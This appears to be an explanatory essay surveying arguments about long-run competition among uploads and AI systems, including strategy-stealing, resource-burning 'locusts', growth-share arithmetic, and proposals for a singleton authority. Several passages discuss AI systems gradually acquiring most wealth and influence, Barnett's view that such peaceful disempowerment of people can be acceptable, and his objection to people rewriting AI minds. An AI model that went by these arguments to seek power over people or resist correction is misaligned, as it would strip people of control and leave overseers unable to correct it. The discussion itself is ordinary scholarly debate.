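Bostrom's two scenarios about uploads, the software copies of human minds, show how competition could eliminate what people value. In the first, uploads hire one module to do their accounts, another to put their thoughts into words, and finally one to make their personal decisions. Uploads that insist on thinking for themselves enjoy it but get less done. In the second, mental modules that anyone can copy and recombine might work better in arrangements unlike human minds, which may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. Such an arrangement might have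 no feelings of its own, just as most people think a company feels nothing beyond what its employees feel. If nothing inside it felt anything either, the world could contain advanced technology and nobody to enjoy it.

In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers stay conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive work that improves some measure of output very slightly. Humour, friendship, dancing and sport presumably helped people's ancestors survive and have children, but they might not help anyone compete in the future.

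Both scenarios require much stronger competition than most people in rich countries face today. Bostrom thinks today's comfort could be temporary. As in Barnett's account of wages, incomes stay well above subsistence only while economies grow faster than populations. That has been possible because children take years to grow up and most couples want only a few. A software mind could copy itself almost instantly. If one such mind and its copies doubled in number every week, they would outnumber people after 33 weeks. No government could guarantee them all an income for long. Competition would push their average income down to what it cost to run them, leaving nothing for hobbies.

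Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as a way of showing off, as the peacock's tail has. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and software minds could reproduce without them. They could also hire auditors to verify their abilities, just as banks today check a borrower's accounts rather than judge his wealth by his watch. And some displays, such as gang violence or the pursuit of fashion, have very little value in themselves.

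In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi discusses "evolutionary futures", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main precedent is the spread of farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each acre, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. In the very long run, farming also made modern medicine and literature possible, so a future that nobody chose is not necessarily bad.

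Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, goes further and argues that competition produced human values. People who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone, so evolution favoured friendship and kindness. It also favoured anger, which makes people punish cheats. Diversity can also survive competition. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet they remain enormously diverse, partly because when one species becomes very common, others benefit from specialising against it.

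Millidge acknowledges that this works only under certain conditions. The competitors must have roughly equal power, have something to gain from one another, and remember who has cheated. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, which is why people follow simple rules such as "do not steal". AI systems might not meet these conditions. They might differ greatly in power, merge instead of trading, or be clever enough to work out the best moment to betray each partner.

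Millidge's argument is a good reason to doubt that competition must destroy everything of value, but a much weaker reason to expect that people will fare well. AI systems of similar strength could evolve a rich culture of loyalty and fairness among themselves and still have no reason to treat people the same way, since people would be far weaker and might have nothing to offer in return.

### Expanding first and enjoying the results later

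The strategy-stealing assumption is that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever works for their rivals. Carlsmith, who takes the term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, imagines a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competing with an AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both first need energy, matter and security. The utilitarian can gather these in the same way as the paperclip maximiser, and only has to behave differently when using them.

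In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman made an early argument of this kind about space settlement. He imagined one civilisation that wanted to fill the universe with happy lives and another that only wanted to spread. Both would send robotic probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe would have to carry an AI system and a huge library of technical knowledge. Instructions to create happy lives once the expansion was over might add a billionth to that library. Since the library would be only a small part of the probe, Shulman guessed that the extra instructions would slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth.

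Suppose the happier civilisation's probes have a head start of 10 light years in some direction. If their rivals' probes are 1% faster, the rivals catch up after the slower probes have gone 1,000 light years, a tiny distance compared with the size of our galaxy, and reach everything beyond that point first. If the rivals' probes are only a trillionth faster, catching up takes 10 trillion light years. Because the universe is expanding, probes could never reach galaxies more than about 20 billion light years away, so the slower probes would still be first to every galaxy they could reach in that direction. Shulman's argument would still work if the difference in speed were a hundred times larger than his trillionth.

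Expansion takes a very long time, and a group's values might change along the way. Shulman answers that computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors, which living things do much less reliably. Bostrom agrees that this could nearly eliminate copying mistakes. But he points out that values can also change when minds learn, grow or combine in new ways, and that preventing all such changes might require a society in which nobody could experiment.

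Shulman's plan also requires great patience, because a civilisation that turned each new star system into a paradise on arrival would have fewer resources left for further probes. And if its probes were conscious and suffered, the expansion could involve a lot of misery before the happy lives began.

### Rivals that want only to expand

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may fail against what he calls locusts, agents that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. His example is a locust that burns up almost an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't want to do this, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips.

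By the calculation above, a 1% advantage would be decisive. The good side could respond by burning galaxies too. Shulman argued that it should do so early, when extra speed would let it claim much more, and stop once there was little left to claim. But this would still waste resources. Suppose both sides have to burn half of everything they reach to keep up with each other. The good side ends up with half of the galaxies, but has only a quarter of the original resources left to enjoy.

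If the rival were a paperclip maximiser, both sides would lose from this waste and would agree to slow down. The same is true of an arms race between two countries that would each rather spend the money on something else. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about races of this kind, because better technology may make agreements easier to negotiate and enforce. Locusts would refuse any such agreement, because burning resources is what they want.

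How much the locusts could take depends partly on whether it is easier to defend a star system than to attack it. In a comment below Carlsmith's talk, one reader puts the chance that defence has the advantage at around 80%, and estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. Stars are far apart, so an attacker would need a lot of resources to reach a settled defender. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defence has the advantage. Even if they are right, defences protect only what a group already holds, and don't help it reach an unclaimed galaxy first.

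Good values could also be a disadvantage in more ordinary ways. Someone who refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies available. Someone who wants to protect human bodies has to guard a vulnerable target. If the most effective strategy involves a lot of suffering, a decent group may hesitate while a careless one goes ahead. Carlsmith argues that we can learn little about all possible political systems from about a century of data, which weakens the common argument that the success of liberal democracies is evidence that decency pays.

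Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to pick the most dangerous possible rival, because locusts might never exist. But they could emerge gradually. A firm that at first wants profits so it can make good furniture may grow faster if its managers come to care about growth itself. If this happens often enough, the most powerful agents may end up resembling locusts, even if nobody set out to create one.

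### When there is nothing left to claim

Suppose two groups start with equal resources and both earn 10% a year, continuously compounded. One reinvests everything and grows by 10%, while the other spends 1% of its holdings each year on art, leisure and other things it values, so it grows by 9%. Like the less patient owner in the earlier example, the second group gets richer, but its share of total resources shrinks.

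| Years | Slower group's holdings, compared with the start | Slower group's holdings, compared with the faster group's | Slower group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 50 | 90 times | 61% | 38% |
| 100 | 8,100 times | 37% | 27% |
| 230 | 980 million times | 10% | 9% |

For 230 years, the slower group's share shrinks but its holdings never fall, and the lost share hardly matters while the total is growing. If resources then run out, the group is left with about 9% of everything, less than a fifth of what it would have had if it had kept pace. After that, it can get more only by buying or taking resources from the other group.

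The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use. If energy use grew by 10% a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in roughly 300 years. After that, growth would depend on expansion to other stars, which is much slower.

The gap could also widen faster than in the table. In a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Tom Davidson considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. A group that began with more than half of all resources and didn't trade would then get an ever larger share of output, even if it was no thriftier than anyone else. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead could outgrow everyone else without fighting, by claiming the unowned resources of the solar system. Those resources might give it a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth from the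 Sun.

If star systems are easy to defend, whoever holds them when the expansion ends could keep them indefinitely, according to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. In that case, a 9% share would be very secure but also very hard to increase.

However, the slower group doesn't have to give up everything it enjoys to keep up. It fell behind because its spending grew along with its wealth. The next table compares this with three other ways of spending. In each of the last three rows, the group spends the same amount in the first year.

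| What the group spends before expansion ends | Its share after 230 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The same amount every year | 47% |
| An amount that grows by 5% a year | 44% |
| 1% of its current holdings every year | 9% |

If its spending grows by 5% a year, the group could enjoy about 100,000 times as much art and leisure at the end as at the start and still keep nearly half of everything. This strongly supports Shulman's view, as long as both groups earn the same return and the group keeps its values and self-control for 230 years. The argument doesn't apply to a rival that grows faster because it is more ruthless.

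### Is a small, secure share a loss?

Bostrom would call the 9% outcome a disaster even if the slower group were safe and comfortable, because the other 91% could have supported meaningful lives. He compares agents that care only about expansion to a fire that consumes those resources. In an essay on the moral case for giving AI systems legal autonomy, Barnett says he thinks disempowerment can be acceptable if it is peaceful, meaning that people keep their rights and a decent standard of living while AI systems gradually acquire most of the wealth and influence. He distinguishes this from violent disempowerment, in which AI systems kill or rob people.

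Barnett asks us to imagine genetically engineered people who exist only to serve their parents, and whose parents may rewrite their minds if they develop other wishes. Most of us would find this horrifying. He argues that we should object just as strongly to treating a sophisticated AI system that way, because the material a mind is made of doesn't matter morally. Parents accept that their children will one day run the world, and people could think of AI systems the same way.

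Bostrom agrees that it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. He fears a world of machines that feel nothing, while Barnett expects advanced AI systems to have rich inner lives and complicated goals. They therefore disagree largely about what AI systems will be like.

Suppose people hold 9% of all resources. If AI systems use the rest as well as people would, nothing is lost. If they use it half as well, the future is about 55% as good as it could have been, and if their activities are worthless, it is 9% as good. If they cause suffering, and the harm is only a tenth as large as the good people would have done with the same resources, it roughly cancels out the good people do with their 9%.

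Barnett argues that consciousness is common among animals, which suggests that it does something useful and would probably arise in AI systems that do similar things. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether any intelligent agent that can reflect on itself would be conscious. If so, even a world of locusts would contain a lot of consciousness. But something useful in an animal's brain may be unnecessary in a machine with a different design, as Bostrom's first scenario assumes, and nobody understands consciousness well enough to settle the question.

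Barnett also leans towards the view that what matters is whether beings get what they prefer, even if they don't feel pleasure or pain as people do. This makes his position less dependent on consciousness, but it awkwardly implies that the expansion of locusts would be good, because locusts prefer to expand. Carlsmith makes a similar point with a market in which one unconscious agent maximises staples and another maximises paperclips. Both might get what they want, but many people would see nothing valuable in the result.

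Bostrom's argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that more resources for good purposes keep making the world better, so that 50% of the reachable universe is far better than 9%. This is plausible for someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, but much less so for someone who mainly wants a good life for themselves and the people they love, since 9% would provide that many times over. Thezvi, for instance, was happy to let others own galaxies.

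In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) agrees with Bostrom about the size of the stakes. He gives people a better than 80% chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe, but expects the resulting future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If those figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 72%. He contrasts his position with "easy eutopia", the view that a wide range of futures would come close to the best, and a small human share matters much less if that view is right.

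Nobody knows which AI systems will matter morally, so it seems sensible for people to avoid permanently giving up most resources before they find out. People who still hold resources could share them with AI systems later, but they might be unable to recover what they had given to machines that felt nothing. However, waiting could be unjust if AI systems already deserve a share. Barnett favours extending freedoms to them gradually.

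### Why the market might not protect what people value

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people's own spending would be enough to keep art and friendship going, even if people value both.

More productive rivals might take people's property, by force or through unfair laws. Even if existing property were safe, the fastest expanders would get most of the rest of the universe, which nobody owns yet.

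People's values might also change. If 1% of the people who hold a set of values abandon it each generation and nobody joins, only 37% remain after a hundred generations. The group can avoid this only if its members almost never change their minds or enough outsiders join. Bostrom suggests that people who alter their own minds could appoint somebody they trust, perhaps a copy of themselves, to reverse any change they would not have approved of beforehand.

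Finally, the survival of a way of life is what economists call a public good, because everyone who cares about it benefits whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a $1 billion fund would preserve a way of life, and a million people would each be willing to pay $2,000 to preserve it. If they all paid $1,000, they would all be better off. But if each person's contribution raises the chance of success by only one in a million, that increase is worth a fifth of a cent to her. So they all keep their money, and the way of life disappears even though they all wanted to save it.

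Bostrom proposes changing what competition rewards. A government could ban minds that hand over all their thinking to modules, but it would lose the large amount of useful work they do. He prefers to tax these minds and subsidise those that keep the valued way of life.

Such a tax could be low. In the example of the two groups, a tax of 0.5% a year on the faster group's holdings, paid to the slower group, would make both grow by 9.5% and keep them equal forever. A tax of 0.1% would be enough to keep the slower group's share from falling below 10%.

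### The case for a single authority

A tax like this works only if nobody can escape it. Suppose one country uses it to keep its two groups equal, and so grows by 9.5% a year. Another country consists only of people who reinvest everything, and grows by 10%. If the two countries start out equal, the first has a tenth of the second's resources after 460 years. The tax protects the slower group from competition within its own country, but not from competition abroad. The first country might also foresee this and abolish the tax long before it falls behind.

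Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, could control this kind of competition. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or a stable alliance. *What is a Singleton?* adds that one could arise even without a government, if everyone came to share the same basic values or followed a moral code of favouring others who followed it.

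Assadi considers a world government one of three ways out. The others are an agreement among independent groups to restrain themselves, and defence so strong that groups could ignore their rivals. Assadi's historical example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers couldn't reach them. Shulman's plan also relies partly on defence, because a group must hold what it has claimed until it is ready to enjoy it.

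Small communities have restrained themselves without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting the number of licences and dividing the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved along by one each day and watched one another for cheating. Rival powers would find this much harder, because either side might secretly sabotage the means of enforcement. Assadi gave the same warning about deals between AI systems. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program would accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

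Competition may also be harmless in some special cases. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a model by Liam Patell in which states can keep looking after their citizens under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

If any one of Assadi's three ways out would be enough to prevent an evolutionary future, that future requires all three to fail. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of failing, given that the others have failed, should put the probability of all three failing at 12.5%. To bring it below 1%, they would have to give each nearly an 80% chance of success. Assadi doesn't offer his own estimates, but he thinks it would be a serious mistake to rule out such a future.

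The remedy could be worse than the problem. Bostrom warned in his original paper that a singleton might turn into a permanent, oppressive regime. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that a global dictatorship could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its leaders would have no freer country to compare it with. Carlsmith compares trying to stop dangerous rivals from emerging to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children so they could not overthrow him. An authority might have to monitor what kinds of minds people create, how fast they reproduce and where they settle. It might misjudge these matters and suppress the experiments through which people would have discovered something better.

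Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some restraints on competition, at least on "locusts", agents that want only to expand. Banning the creation of locusts would leave far more freedom than trying to decide what everyone should value, though enforcing the ban would mean inspecting the most powerful AI systems. The authority that enforces it might not need to last forever. If settled star systems turn out to be easy to defend, it would be needed mainly until expansion ended and each group had secured its share, but if they are easy to attack, it would be needed for as long as there was anything to fight over.
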